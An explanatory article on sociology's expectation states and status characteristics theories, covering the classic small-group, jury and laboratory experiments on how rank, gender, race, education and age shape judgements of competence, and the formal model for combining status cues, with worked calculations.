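# Status characteristics theory and expectation states: how names, categories and prestige shape judgements of competence and worth

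## What status is and what expectation states theory set out to explain

Expectation states theory is a research programme in sociology about how people working on a shared task come to rank one another. The sociologist Joseph Berger began it in 1958, and a group centred on Stanford University developed it over several decades. Its central claim is that people guess, often without noticing, who in a group will be useful, and that these guesses determine who speaks, whom the others consult, whose ideas are praised and who gives way in a disagreement. Much of the programme concerns guesses based on gender, race, education or occupation. The sociologist Joel Podolny later made a related argument that buyers use a firm's prestige to judge quality they cannot see. More recently, researchers have examined whether language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce their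 own, judge people by similar signals.

### Status, wealth, power and popularity

Status is a ranking of people, groups or organisations by the esteem and respect others give them. Max Weber treated it, along with resources and power, as one of three bases of inequality. Ridgeway (2014), in *Why Status Matters for Inequality*, argues that American sociologists have since concentrated on the other two and treated status as a side topic. Part of the reason is that status is harder to locate than wealth or power. People own wealth, and power usually comes with a position that controls resources, but status rests on widely shared beliefs about which kinds of people deserve esteem.

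In most settings the rich, the powerful and the respected are largely the same people, which makes the effects of wealth, power and status hard to separate. Ridgeway separates them with the case of a man and a woman who hold equivalent leadership posts and have access to the same resources. The man has more influence because others see him as a little more capable in the job. Since the two leaders are equal in wealth and power, his advantage must come from a belief about men. Ridgeway concludes that status is a cause of material inequality in its own right, because such small advantages add up over many encounters and steer some people towards better positions.

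Status also differs from popularity. People can defer to a colleague whose company they do not enjoy, and be fond of one whose advice they ignore. In *How People Interact in Conferences* (1955), the Harvard social psychologist Robert Bales describes a set of experiments in which the man whom a discussion group ranked highest for ideas had about an even chance of also being its best-liked member after the first meeting, but about a one in ten chance by the end of the fourth. Bales noticed that suggestions, which a group needs to finish its work, provoke more negative reactions than information or opinions do, so the behaviour that earned a member respect also made him less liked.

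### Equals who became unequal

Bales mainly wanted to know what happens when strangers have to decide something together. In his laboratory, which dates from 1947, observers sat behind a one-way mirror, with the participants' knowledge, and watched groups of two to seven Harvard students who did not know one another. Nobody introduced the students, appointed a chair or proposed a procedure. Each member read a five-page account of a human relations problem facing an administrator, without knowing whether the others had read the same facts. The group then had 40 minutes to agree on what the administrator should do. The observers assigned every statement, question and gesture to one of twelve categories and recorded who made it and to whom. They coded 15 to 20 acts a minute. Each group met four times, and after every meeting the members answered a questionnaire about one another.

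The students were as similar in social standing as Bales could make them, but they still formed a hierarchy. A member who was speaking tended to continue for longer than chance would predict. Members who spoke early began to build a reputation, and those whose suggestions were accepted went on to make more. Eventually the members ranked one another by ability at the task.

Berger, Rosenholtz and Zelditch (1980), in *Status Organizing Processes*, summarise these results as inequalities in members' opportunities to participate, how much they contributed, how favourably others evaluated their contributions, and how much influence they had over the decision. The resulting hierarchy is called the group's power and prestige order. The four inequalities were correlated. Members who initiated the most acts also received the most from others, and they tended to come top when members named who had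 the best ideas, guided the discussion and showed leadership.

Berger and colleagues also describe the order as quite stable once it had emerged. Bales's own account is more qualified. When members agreed after the first meeting on who had the best ideas, they often challenged that person in the second but then rallied round him, and the original ranking tended to survive. When they had not agreed, one would-be leader replaced another throughout the four meetings. This exception fits the explanation Berger went on to propose, since a hierarchy that rests on shared guesses about ability should hold only where people share them.

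### Unequals who stayed unequal

Bales had deliberately kept outside rank out of his groups. In the 1950s Fred Strodtbeck, Rita James and Charles Hawkins, working on the Chicago Jury Project, studied groups that included it. They had people from real jury rolls deliberate as mock juries. Men participated more and had more influence than women, as did people in higher-status occupations compared with those in lower-status ones. Gender and occupation also predicted who became foreman and whom fellow jurors judged competent. Such inequality might be less expected in a jury, since the law gives every juror one vote and no rank.

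Later jury research supports the finding on class better than the finding on gender. The original mock trials used a civil case. According to the 1970 review *Jury Research in America*, researchers who tried to repeat the work with a criminal case reported conflicting results for men and women. In a doctoral dissertation, Dow found that jurors of higher and lower status tended to take different roles, but concluded that some findings about small groups do not carry over to juries, possibly because jurors are supposed to treat each other as equals whatever their sex, education or occupation. In the largest test, *Representation through Participation*, Cornwell and Hans (2011) analysed questionnaires from 2,189 jurors who had sat on 302 real criminal juries in four American jurisdictions in 2000 and 2001. Jurors rated their own participation from 1 to 7. Those with no more than a high-school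 education rated themselves about a quarter of a point below those with postgraduate training, a modest but reliable difference. Women and men did not differ overall, although women in Los Angeles reported less participation than women elsewhere. Black jurors rated themselves about 0.4 of a point higher than white jurors did, contrary to what Cornwell and Hans had expected from earlier research on small groups.

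These are jurors' own estimates of how much they took part. Participation is only one of the four inequalities, and a juror can talk a great deal without persuading anyone. The older pattern seems to persist in the choice of leader. Feller (2017), in *One Voice Among Many*, recorded 22 mock juries and found that women and people of colour were under-represented as forepersons and met more resistance when they put themselves forward.

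Juries were one case among many. Berger, Cohen and Zelditch (1971), in *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction*, pointed to more than a dozen investigations from 1950 to 1965 with the same result. On the ward rounds of a psychiatric hospital, the administrator spoke more than the chief resident, the chief resident more than the other residents, and the most passive resident more than the most assertive nurse. In the crews of B-26 bombers, pilots swayed group decisions more than navigators did, and navigators more than gunners. The pilots prevailed even when they were objectively wrong, and even when the task was to make up a story about an ambiguous picture, which has nothing to do with flying. Berger and colleagues condensed all this into one generalisation. When members of a group working on a task differ in some socially ranked attribute, that difference sets the group's power and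 prestige order "whether or not the status characteristic is related to the group task". (A status characteristic is an attribute, such as gender or military rank, of which people widely regard one state as worthier and more competent than another.)

### The puzzle and the proposed answer

This left two things to explain. The first was why the four inequalities arise together, when a group could in principle consult one member most, hear most from another and follow a third. The second was why they correspond to members' rank outside the group almost from the first minute, whereas the equals Bales studied had needed time to work out an order.

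Berger's answer to both was the performance expectation, an often unconscious guess about how useful a person's contributions to the task will be, relative to someone else's. Unlike an opinion about a single remark, it covers many contributions still to come. People's expectations of themselves are always higher than, lower than or equal to those they hold for a particular partner at a particular task, and can reverse when the partner changes. Berger first used the idea to explain how the equals in Bales's groups became unequal. Berger, Cohen and Zelditch (1965), in *Status characteristics and expectation states*, then extended it to people who differ in rank before they meet.

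The guess takes effect through a cycle. Suppose the members of a hospital committee choosing a new scheduling system expect more from Ruth than from Daniel, though they have never discussed this.

1. When a question comes up, people look to Ruth or ask what she thinks. She gets more chances to contribute.
2. Ruth shares the expectation, so she speaks readily. Daniel shares it too, and he keeps quiet unless he is sure of his point.
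3. The others hear the contributions through the same expectation, and a proposal that seems shrewd from Ruth seems merely reasonable from Daniel.
4. When the two disagree, the others suspect that Daniel has missed something. So does Daniel, and he gives way.
5. By the end Ruth has offered more ideas, received more praise and won more of the arguments. Everyone, Daniel included, can now see that she is the abler of the two, and at the next meeting they expect more of her again.

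The sequence would run the same way whether or not Ruth is better at choosing scheduling systems. The expectation is self-fulfilling because it produces the evidence that seems to confirm it. Steps 3 and 4 have some direct support. Berger and colleagues, in their 1980 review, cite studies by William Foote Whyte and Muzafer Sherif in which group members judged one another's performances by existing reputation, regardless of how well they had objectively done. The bomber pilots who prevailed while wrong are an example of step 4. Ridgeway adds that expectations affect how well people perform, so a false guess can become partly true over time.

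The cycle accounts for the first half of the puzzle because chances to speak, contributions, evaluations and influence all have a single cause. Talkativeness alone could also explain the pattern in Bales's groups, since people who talk a lot naturally collect more responses and win more points. It explains the bomber crews less well, because their members' ranks were fixed long before anyone spoke in the experiment, and their influence followed those ranks. Status that exists before a group meets also explains the second half of the puzzle. If people arrive with beliefs about pilots and gunners, or about men and women, they already have their guesses when the meeting starts, and the group does not need to work out an order by trial.

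No one can observe an expectation, and the encyclopaedia entry *Expectation States Theory* states that the theory assumes only that people behave *as if* they had made the comparison. If researchers inferred the expectation from the deference and then used it to explain the deference, their argument would be circular. They avoid this by predicting expectations from something they know beforehand, such as military rank, and then checking the behaviour.

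Expectations have three sources. The first is the characteristics people bring with them, such as gender, education or a known skill. The second is rewards, since members tend to infer that someone who earns more or has a larger office is more capable. The third is behaviour in the group itself, such as who speaks first, who sounds confident and whose suggestions others take up. The students in Bales's groups had little else to go on, which is why their order took time to form. Where people differ visibly from the start, their characteristics shape most of the early expectations, and the behaviour that follows reinforces them. The 1980 review reports that outside rank had less effect the better members already knew each other.

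### Where the theory applies

Berger and colleagues limited the theory with scope conditions, which state the circumstances under which it makes predictions. One is task orientation, meaning that members want to accomplish something that can succeed or fail and believe that their contributions affect the outcome. The other is collective orientation, meaning that members consider it legitimate and necessary to take one another's opinions into account, so each will adopt someone else's answer if it seems right.

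A jury meets both conditions, because the jurors must reach a verdict that they think can be right or wrong, and they are supposed to listen to one another and be willing to change their minds. A dinner party has no correct answer to reach, so the guests have no reason to work out whose judgement to trust. Some guests will still dominate the conversation, and some will be better liked than others, but the theory makes no prediction about either. Berger and colleagues treat joking, tension and affection as the product of a separate process, which agrees with Bales's finding that by the fourth meeting the best-liked man was seldom the man with the best ideas.

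The boundary is not sharp, however. In groups with a task, inequalities grow larger, more closely correlated and more stable as members become more committed to solving it together. Some later experiments dropped the requirement of collective orientation, and status still shaped expectations. This widens the theory's reach considerably, because people make many judgements of competence alone, such as when they mark an essay or read a job application.

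Expectation states theory is a family of theories that share the idea of a performance expectation. Separate branches cover how equals develop a hierarchy, how people come to see a hierarchy as legitimate, and what rewards they think each member deserves. The best developed theory, status characteristics theory, deals with groups whose members differ in rank before they begin.

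## How a category becomes a guess about competence

In the bomber crews, a pilot's rank gave him influence over a task that had nothing to do with flying. To explain how rank in one setting gives people influence in another, Berger and his colleagues had to specify which attributes have this effect, what people infer from them, and when.

### Specific and diffuse characteristics

A specific status characteristic implies competence at a limited range of tasks. Reading ability is an example, because people value reading well above reading badly and expect good and poor readers to perform differently at certain tasks. A diffuse status characteristic implies both particular skills and general competence. Berger and colleagues, in their 1980 review, illustrate the difference with logical ability, which applies to a recognisable class of tasks, and intelligence, which applies to no task in particular.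 By their definition, sex is a diffuse status characteristic in any population whose members value one sex above the other, associate each sex with particular skills, such as mechanical ability, and believe that one sex is more capable overall.

Because the definition is conditional, no attribute has status by nature. Gender could be a status characteristic in one country or decade but not in another. A person's state on a characteristic, like an expectation, matters only relative to a particular partner's.

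### Five premises

Barnum, McLeer and Markovsky (2016), in *Status Characteristics and Self-Categorization*, list five propositions at the core of the theory. In plain terms they are:

1. A characteristic is salient, meaning that it counts, if it differentiates the people present or if they believe it bears on the task.
2. People treat a salient characteristic as a sign of ability at the task unless something shows it to be irrelevant. This is the burden of proof.
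3. When someone new joins, people add what they infer about the newcomer to the expectations they have already formed. This is sequencing.
4. Each person combines everything salient into one expectation for themselves and one for the other person. The difference between the two is the expectation advantage.
5. The larger a person's expectation advantage over someone else, the higher that person stands in the power and prestige order, and the less often he or she gives way.

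Because of salience, the value of an attribute depends on who else is in the group. Suppose a woman with a bachelor's degree joins a committee to plan a town's anniversary parade. If the other members left school at 18, the degree differentiates her from them and they expect more of her. If they all have bachelor's degrees, it differentiates nobody and has no effect. If they all have doctorates, education is salient again, but she now holds the lower state and her degree counts against her. A shared attribute can still matter if it is relevant to the task. If the members believed that a university education helped people plan parades, a degree they all shared would raise their expectations of everyone.

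In the burden-of-proof premise, the most demanding of the five, Berger and colleagues assume that people treat a colleague's degree as relevant to the job in hand unless they have a reason to think it is not. They give the example of a professor and a student on a basketball court. Most people already believe that academic standing and athletic ability are independent, so neither player infers the other's athletic ability from their position at the university. With an unfamiliar task, people hold no such belief, and nothing blocks the inference. A diffuse characteristic carries over easily to new tasks because it comes with a belief about general ability. A specific skill can also carry over, less directly, if people take success at mathematical puzzles, say, as a sign that someone is good at solving problems in general.

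Order matters when a group's membership changes. When a college student works on a puzzle with a schoolchild and a graduate student then takes the child's place, the expectations formed while working with the child persist if the situation stays the same. They combine with the less flattering comparison with the graduate student.

Together, the premises explain why outside rank had an effect even on unrelated tasks in the early studies. They also allow the effect to be larger where people already link the characteristic with the task. Berger and his colleagues designed an experiment to test the premises directly.

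### The standard experiment

The experimenters needed a task about which nobody had prior beliefs, and a partner about whom each participant knew one chosen fact. For the task, they invented an ability called "contrast sensitivity", which they described as unrelated to artistic or mathematical talent. On each trial, the participant looked at a large rectangle made up of small black and white ones and judged which colour covered more area. The areas were so close that people chose each colour about half the time, but the experimenters said that every trial had a correct answer and supplied scores that people like the participants had supposedly achieved.

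They met the second requirement with partitions and a machine. Each participant sat alone at a console of buttons and lights. Both people in a session had the same status, but the experimenters told them that one of them held a different rank or came from a different school, and each assumed it was the other person. On every trial, the participant made an initial choice, saw what the partner had supposedly chosen, and then made a final choice. The machine controlled which partner's choice was displayed, and on most trials it showed a disagreement. The experimenters stressed that taking advice was legitimate and that only the final answer mattered.

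The outcome is P(s), the proportion of disagreements in which the participant stays with their initial answer. Someone who stays with it in 15 of 20 disagreements has a P(s) of 0.75. A high value means that the participant resisted influence. The machine fixes each person's chances to answer and the feedback each receives, so influence is the only one of the four inequalities in a power and prestige order that can vary.

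Researchers usually summarise an experiment of this kind with a straight line:

P(s) = m + q × (expectation advantage)

Here m is the proportion of stays for someone who has no advantage over the partner, and q measures how steeply staying rises with the advantage. *Seeing the Forest Through the Trees* (Thye and Kalkhoff, 2009) tabulates 28 experiments, in which m mostly lies between 0.55 and 0.71. People lean towards their own judgement even when they have no reason to think it better than the partner's, so the evidence for a status effect is a difference in P(s) between conditions, not a P(s) above one half.

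### Rank, education, race and age

The best-known test used 180 Air Force staff sergeants. Berger and colleagues told some that their partner was a captain and others that he was an airman third class. The partner was always said to be from a distant unit, so that neither man could command the other. Some sergeants learned nothing else. Others also heard how their score on a military classification test compared with the partner's, and the higher-ranking man always had the higher score. A last group heard in addition that people with high scores did better at contrast sensitivity. The table gives P(s) for each group.

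| What the sergeant knew about the partner | Partner an airman | Partner a captain |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Rank and relative test score | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Rank, test score, and that high scorers do better at the task | 0.88 | 0.74 |

All three comparisons went in the predicted direction. The first is the closest to ordinary life, where strangers often know only each other's category, but it is also the weakest. These sergeants stayed 30.7 times on average against an airman and 28.7 times against a captain. Individual sergeants varied so much that this difference of two answers is only about one and a half standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The differences in the other two rows are too large for chance to explain well. In interviews afterwards, sergeants doubted that they differed much in ability from younger enlisted men, and Berger and colleagues suggest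 that the extra information removed this doubt.

In 1968 James Moore told 45 junior college students that their partner came from a nearby high school, and 40 others that their partner came from Stanford. Those who thought they had more education than their partner were harder to influence. Telling about half of each group that people from the better-educated institution did better at the task made no significant difference. The students seem to have assumed the connection already, as the burden-of-proof principle predicts. The effect was small. Balkwell (1990), in *Status Characteristics & Social Interaction*, calculates an expectation advantage of about 0.39 for a single differentiating characteristic with no established link to the task. With that value, the line that Thye and Kalkhoff report for Moore's data gives a P(s) of roughly 0.68 for students with a high-school partner and 0.63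 for those with a Stanford partner.

Murray Webster and James Driskell studied race in 1978, with 63 participants. White participants who knew only that their partner was black had a P(s) of 0.677. A second group learned that they had scored low, and their partner high, on two abilities, in a comparison where race played no part. Their P(s) was 0.508. A third group received the same ability information and also had a black partner, and their P(s) was 0.583. The partner's race therefore raised P(s) by about seven percentage points, making white participants harder to persuade even when they knew the partner had scored higher. Balkwell found that a model in which people combine the two kinds of information fitted these results well.

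Age also shapes guesses about competence. In experiments by Larry Hembroff and colleagues, women students aged 17 to 21 met a partner over a television link, either an 11-year-old girl who said she liked dolls and her brother's electric train or a 38-year-old woman who liked films and music. Students who knew nothing else about the partner had a P(s) of 0.676 with the girl and 0.599 with the woman.

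There is less evidence on salience. Berger and colleagues acknowledged in 1980 that researchers had mostly assumed, without testing it separately, that an attribute counts if people differ on it. Researchers had done more work on attributes that people share. In 1977, Webster told participants that they were better or worse than their partner at the task, and told some of them that both partners were average at two other abilities. Hearing about these shared traits made almost no difference. Among participants told they were better at the task, P(s) was 0.74 for those who heard about the shared traits and 0.73 for those who did not. Among those told they were worse, the figures were 0.42 and 0.41.

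Earlier results are less consistent. Marjorie Seashore had white women from a junior college work with a supposed partner who was white or black and attended either Stanford or the junior college, and found no differences. Her participants had also seen on a form that the partner shared their age and sex. Bernard Cohen and two colleagues suspected that these similarities had weakened the effect of race and education. In a new version, they found that telling participants the partner was the same age did reduce the effect. That result is hard to reconcile with the present theory, in which a shared age has no bearing on the task and should not count.

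### Favouritism, stereotypes and averages

People might simply favour their own group. Self-categorisation theory, from British social psychology, holds that people who are unsure of an answer are influenced by members of their own group and discount outsiders. For the higher-status group, this theory and status characteristics theory make the same prediction, that men will listen more to men. For the lower-status group, favouritism alone should lead women to listen more to women, whereas a status belief should lead them to defer to men, because both groups recognise it.

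The Air Force experiment separates status from favouritism. A staff sergeant is an enlisted man, like an airman and unlike a captain, so a sergeant who favoured his own side would have resisted the captain more than the airman, but he resisted the captain less. In Moore's experiment the partner was an outsider in both conditions, so favouritism gives no reason to prefer the one from Stanford. Status differences also showed in conversation: according to Berger and colleagues, studies of mixed-race work groups around 1960 found that black members talked more to white members than to other black members. In a 1956 survey of college students that Berger and colleagues cite, over 90% of men and 80% of women rated males superior to females "overall".

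People do still favour their own group. In *Group Membership and Social Influence*, Barnum and Markovsky (2007) found that members of a participant's own group had more influence than outsiders in a standardised collective task. Barnum and colleagues later proposed that group membership is a separate cue that operates alongside status, and provisionally assumed that the two have equal weight. If so, a lower-status person may feel pulled between deferring to a higher-status outsider and siding with their own group, and weak deference in an experiment could mean that loyalty has cancelled part of a status effect.

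A status belief is also narrower than a stereotype. The 1980 review cites studies in which men and women agreed closely on what the sexes are like, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.96 between their judgements. Both described women as kinder, gentler, more patient, neater and more artistic than men. These compliments did not give women a higher ranking, because people rated men as more intelligent and more logical. A group can therefore have low status even when its stereotype is affectionate. The rest of the stereotype still determines which skills people expect of whom on particular tasks.

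Statistical discrimination is harder to distinguish from status effects. Economists use the term for an employer who cannot observe how productive an applicant will be and relies on beliefs about the average for the applicant's group. That explanation depends on beliefs about group averages at the work in question, which participants could not have held about contrast sensitivity because the experimenters had invented it. It also does not explain why the applicant would defer, whereas in the standard experiment the disadvantaged person often changes an answer.

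An economist could reply that people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so it is sensible to guess at an unknown ability from a degree. An experiment by Lee Freese is consistent with this. He tested participants on "meaning insight", another invented ability, and told some that people who had it were also good at predicting social behaviour, and others that such people were bad at it. In a seemingly unrelated second experiment on contrast sensitivity, the insight score affected P(s) only for those who believed that the two talents went together. Participants stopped generalising when they had evidence that talents trade off, as a reasonable guesser would. Status and statistical accounts can therefore predict the same behaviour on an unfamiliar task. They differ more clearly once people can judge the work itself. A group average only stands in for missing information and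 should then stop mattering, whereas an expectation can affect how good the work seems.

### Men, women and the type of task

The premises imply that the effect of gender in a mixed-sex group depends on the task. On a neutral task, gender is salient because it differentiates the members, and the burden of proof extends it to the task, so men should have a modest advantage. On a task seen as masculine, people already associate men with the required skill, so the connection is more direct and the advantage should be larger. On a feminine task, the existing association favours women, so the advantage should reverse. In a single-sex group working on a neutral task, gender should make no difference.

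In *Power Displays Between Women and Men in Discussions of Gender-Linked Tasks* (1988), John Dovidio and colleagues had mixed-sex pairs discuss a masculine topic, a feminine one and one linked to neither sex, and recorded signs of power in their speech and non-verbal behaviour. Men showed more of these signs on the masculine and neutral topics, but women showed more on most measures when the topic was feminine. A theory that men are more assertive by temperament does not explain this reversal. The result for the neutral topic is just as important, because a theory based only on knowledge of the subject would predict equality there.

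Older studies in the 1980 review had consistent results on neutral tasks. In a 1965 study, women gave way more often than men when judging ambiguous images. In a 1976 study, the experimenters gave the leader of each three-person group information that the others lacked, and followers asked male leaders for it more often than female leaders. Male and female leaders had the same useful information, so knowledge cannot explain the difference.

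### How large the effect is, and how far to trust it

James Driskell and Brian Mullen's *Status, Expectations, and Behavior* (1990), a meta-analysis pooling the results of many studies, found that status affected behaviour through the expectations people formed, as the theory requires. These expectations are easy to doubt because P(s) records only the resulting behaviour, and Kalkhoff, Melamed and colleagues returned to the problem of measuring them in *Cracking the Black Box* (2020).

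Kalkhoff and Thye (2006), in *Expectation States Theory and Research*, carried out the first formal meta-analysis of the link from expectations to influence, after noting that reported effects varied in size, sometimes widely. Their 2009 update covered 28 experiments with some 3,200 people. The slope q was positive in every experiment, but it ranged from 0.005 to 0.220, with a middle value of about 0.095. At that value, moving from the lower to the higher state of one characteristic with no known link to the task raises P(s) by about seven percentage points, or roughly two answers in 25. A difference of that size is easy to overlook in a single meeting, but in a real group it could grow through the cycle of speaking, praise and deference, which the experiments exclude.

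Part of the variation comes from the equipment. Thye and Kalkhoff found steeper slopes when participants met by video and shallower ones in a computerised version, compared with the original console. Much of the variation remained unexplained after they allowed for equipment, number of trials and sample size. The collection covers only experiments that fit the theory's formal model and report enough detail to analyse, and it omits Seashore's null result.

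Critics object that the setting is artificial, since nobody outside a laboratory judges rectangles with a stranger behind a partition. Defenders answer that the artificiality is deliberate, because the studies of ward rounds, juries and bomber crews were realistic but left too many possible causes. This is a good defence of the direction of the effect but not of its size. The slope shifts when researchers replace a console with a video screen, so it is a poor guide to how many points separate a man and a woman in a boardroom. Richer experiments come closer to real settings. *Behavior, Expectations and Status* (2010) reports one with ten conditions that controlled patterns of behaviour as well as status. The theory's predictions accounted for about 72% of the variance and fitted women better than men.

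The participants were also mostly students. The reply is that the theory describes only people who hold a given status belief and satisfy the scope conditions, so students who do both are suitable participants. The sergeants were not students, and they behaved as predicted, though their slope, 0.060, was among the shallower ones.

A more serious worry is that participants were trying to please the experimenter. Someone who hears that their partner attends Stanford, and that taking advice is legitimate, may guess what the researchers hope to see. Three things count against this. Each participant saw only one condition, so nobody could compare a captain with an airman. The experimenters interviewed participants afterwards and excluded those who had acted on suspicions or had misunderstood. The proportion they excluded ranged from none to half, and higher rates went with a lower m but had no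 detectable effect on q.

Pressure to conform also seems to change the baseline rate at which people keep their own answers more than it changes the effect of status. In an experiment by J. David Knottnerus and Theodore Greenstein, participants formed uncommon words from letters on a screen and could then adopt their partner's word. Balkwell attributes the low rate at which they kept their own word to conformity demands, and puts the baseline at about 0.26. Participants still kept their own word more often with a younger partner (32%) than with an older one (20%). This difference appeared even though the setting strained the limits of the theory, which covers only people who care more about solving the task than about being liked.

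The last objection is that beliefs about women's competence have changed a great deal since the 1956 survey in which 80% of women rated males superior. The shallowest slope among the 28 experiments, 0.005, comes from a 2002 study of gender by Martha Foschi and Vanessa Lapointe, with 43 university students. The sample was small and the computerised setting produces shallow slopes anyway, but the result is what one would expect if gender had stopped being a status characteristic for those students. Defenders of the theory can accept this, because the theory predicts deference only where people believe men are more competent. But this answer is legitimate only if researchers measure that belief separately. Otherwise they could read every positive result as support for the theory and every null result as a sign that the belief had faded.

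## How several characteristics combine into one expectation

Two people working together usually differ in several ways. A woman may have more education than the man she works with, or a young man may have scored higher than an older colleague on a test of the skill they need. Status characteristics theory holds that people combine all the salient differences into one expectation. In 1977 Berger, Hamit Fişek, Robert Norman and Morris Zelditch published a mathematical model of this process that predicts the size and direction of differences in behaviour.

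### Chains of inference

The model traces an expectation to paths, which are chains of inference leading from a person to success or failure at the task. Suppose Anna and Mark have to estimate how many visitors a new museum will attract. Nobody associates this task with either sex, but both of them believe that men are generally more competent than women. A path of four links then connects Mark to success:

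1. Mark is a man.
2. Men are generally capable.
3. Generally capable people are good at estimates like this one.
4. People who are good at such estimates succeed.

The third link comes from the burden of proof, since Anna and Mark have no reason to think gender irrelevant. A longer path, with five links, runs through Anna's category: Mark is a man, men are the opposite of women, women are assumed to be less capable, less capable people are assumed to be bad at such estimates, and people who are bad at them fail. This path ends in failure but counts in Mark's favour, because he is the opposite of the person it describes.

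The model represents this with signs. Every link is positive except "is the opposite of", which is negative. Success is positive and failure is negative. The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its links and its outcome. Mark's five-link path is positive because it contains one opposite and ends in failure. Anna also has paths of four and five links, and both are negative.

Proven ability gives shorter paths. If Anna and Mark know that she is good at these estimates and he is bad at them, her path to success has two links, because she has the ability and the ability brings success. Another path, through Mark's low ability, has three links. Balkwell, who sets out the 1977 model step by step, gives the same lengths. A characteristic that people already connect with the task falls in between, with paths of three and four links.

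*Status Characteristics and Performance Expectations* (2002) criticises the step through general competence, arguing that the burden-of-proof assumption is inconsistent with the idea of a generalised expectation. It proposes a reformulation with competing predictions. In Mark's case, if people believe that men are better at things in general, that belief should already cover museum estimates without a further assumption to extend it.

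### How much each path counts

The shorter a path, the more it tells people about how someone will perform. Berger and his co-authors originally estimated the strength of each length from experimental data. Balkwell notes that Fişek, Norman and Max Nelson-Kilger later looked for values that follow from theory. One such formula gives the strength f of a path with i links as

f(i) = 1 − exp(−2.618^(2−i))

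where exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. The number 2.618 is an exchange rate: one path of a given length is worth as much as 2.618 paths that are one link longer. These strengths fit the available data as well as the estimated ones do, and the model also fits twelve experiments run after its publication quite well.

Balkwell got a different exchange rate, 3.192, by assuming that a path of one link has a strength of 0.995, close to certainty, and that a path of seven links has a strength of 0.005.

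| Links in the path | Strength at a rate of 2.618 | Strength at Balkwell's rate of 3.192 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.632 | 0.810 |
| 3 | 0.317 | 0.406 |
| 4 | 0.136 | 0.150 |
| 5 | 0.054 | 0.050 |
| 6 | 0.021 | 0.016 |

The two sets of values are nearly the same for long paths, which represent categories such as gender when the task is unrelated to them. They differ more for short paths, so the weight the model gives to proven ability is less certain. All the calculations below use the 2.618 values.

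The evidence that length matters is limited. Berger and colleagues cite a 1972 experiment by Kervin in which a difference in the task ability itself separated partners more than a difference in something only indirectly relevant. The Air Force and junior college experiments support this only partly, because telling participants that a characteristic predicted success did not reliably increase its effect.

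### The calculation in full

To combine paths with the same sign, the model multiplies together what each path leaves undecided. For Mark, when gender is the only difference:

e⁺ = 1 − (1 − f(4)) × (1 − f(5)) = 1 − 0.8642 × 0.9458 = 0.183

Mark has no negative paths, so his expectation e is +0.183. Anna's is −0.183. Mark's expectation advantage is the difference, 0.183 − (−0.183), which is 0.365 when calculated from the unrounded values.

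Now suppose that Mark also has a university degree and Anna does not. Education has no link to the task either, so it gives him another pair of paths with four and five links. His expectation becomes

e⁺ = 1 − (0.8642 × 0.9458)² = 0.332

which is less than twice 0.183. Researchers call this attenuation: each further piece of information pointing the same way adds less than the one before. Education has added 0.149 to what gender gave him. A third such characteristic would add 0.122, and a fourth 0.100. Without attenuation, someone with enough minor advantages would eventually pass the highest possible expectation, which is 1.

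Next, take education away again and let Anna have proven ability at the task. Her positive paths have two and three links:

e⁺ = 1 − (1 − 0.632) × (1 − 0.317) = 0.749

Her gender still gives her an e⁻ of −0.183. The model combines positive and negative information separately and then adds the two totals:

e = e⁺ + e⁻ = 0.749 − 0.183 = +0.566

Mark's expectation is −0.566, so Anna's advantage over him is 1.133 before rounding.

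The last step uses the same straight line as before to convert an advantage into P(s), the share of disagreements in which a person keeps their own answer. In the 28 experiments that Thye and Kalkhoff tabulate, the middle values are about 0.63 for the baseline m and 0.095 for the slope q. With these values, the model predicts the following.

| What Anna and Mark know | Anna's expectation | Anna's advantage | Anna's P(s) | Mark's P(s) |
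|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender favours Mark | −0.183 | −0.365 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Gender and education favour Mark | −0.332 | −0.664 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Proven ability favours Anna | +0.749 | +1.498 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Proven ability favours Anna, gender favours Mark | +0.566 | +1.133 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

Proven ability easily outweighs gender. It would take seven characteristics like gender, all favouring Mark, to cancel it. But gender still has an effect. Anna would keep her answer in 74% of disagreements, compared with 77% if gender did not count, even though the model assumes everyone knows she is better at the task. Where people doubt the evidence of her ability, the short paths are missing and only the long ones remain.

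The percentages are much less reliable than the order of the rows, because changing only the laboratory equipment can shift q by about half its middle value.

### When the information conflicts

A characteristic that counts in someone's favour contributes 0.183 if their three other characteristics all count against them. If the other three also count in their favour, attenuation reduces its contribution to 0.100. The formula therefore supports only part of what textbooks often call the inconsistency effect, the claim that a piece of information carries extra weight when it is inconsistent with everything else known about a person. The inconsistent characteristic counts for almost twice as much as the consistent one, but it would also have contributed 0.183 if it had been the only thing known about the person.

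When positive and negative information oppose each other, the total moves towards zero, but each characteristic contributes as much as it would alone. In the last row of the table, Anna's ability still adds 0.749 and her gender still takes away 0.183. Berger and colleagues' statement that "conflict in expectations will reduce the effect of all the expectations" is therefore true of the total but not of the parts.

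In the model, inconsistent information has no special power to overturn a person's status, which matters to anyone trying to reduce the disadvantage. One proven talent with no link to the task only offsets one low-status category, and the person needs a second talent to come out ahead. Lee Freese and Bernard Cohen's 1973 experiment fits this. By Balkwell's reading of the data, participants whose age gave them lower status than their partner kept their own answer in 59% of disagreements, while those who also heard that they had scored higher on two abilities kept it in 69%.

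### Do people combine, or ignore what does not fit?

Freese and Cohen concluded instead from that experiment that people balance, meaning that they drop the information that conflicts with the rest. Berger and colleagues illustrate another form of balancing with a male labourer and a female professional. He would think of them as a man and a woman, and she would think of them as a professional and a labourer, so each would see themselves as having the higher status.

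Among Freese and Cohen's participants who scored lower than their partner on both abilities, P(s) was 0.569 when they knew nothing about age and 0.591 when age favoured them. Among those who scored higher, it was 0.738 without age information and 0.694 when age counted against them. Although these differences were small enough to suggest that participants had ignored age, Balkwell found that the combining model predicted all six of the experiment's results to within about 1.5 percentage points. A balancing model also fitted within the range of chance, so the experiment does not show which is right. Balkwell's analysis also depends on his correction of Freese and Cohen's table, in which he believed they had accidentally swapped two sets of results, because the printed figures contradicted their theory and fitted no version of the model.

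Webster and Driskell's experiment on race separates the two accounts better. If people balance, participants who knew that their partner had scored higher should have ignored the partner's race, but white participants were still harder to persuade when the partner was black. Balkwell calculates that, if people balanced, results this far from the prediction would occur only about three times in a hundred. The combining model came within about one percentage point of every result, but this was an easy test because the model had two adjustable constants and only three results to match.

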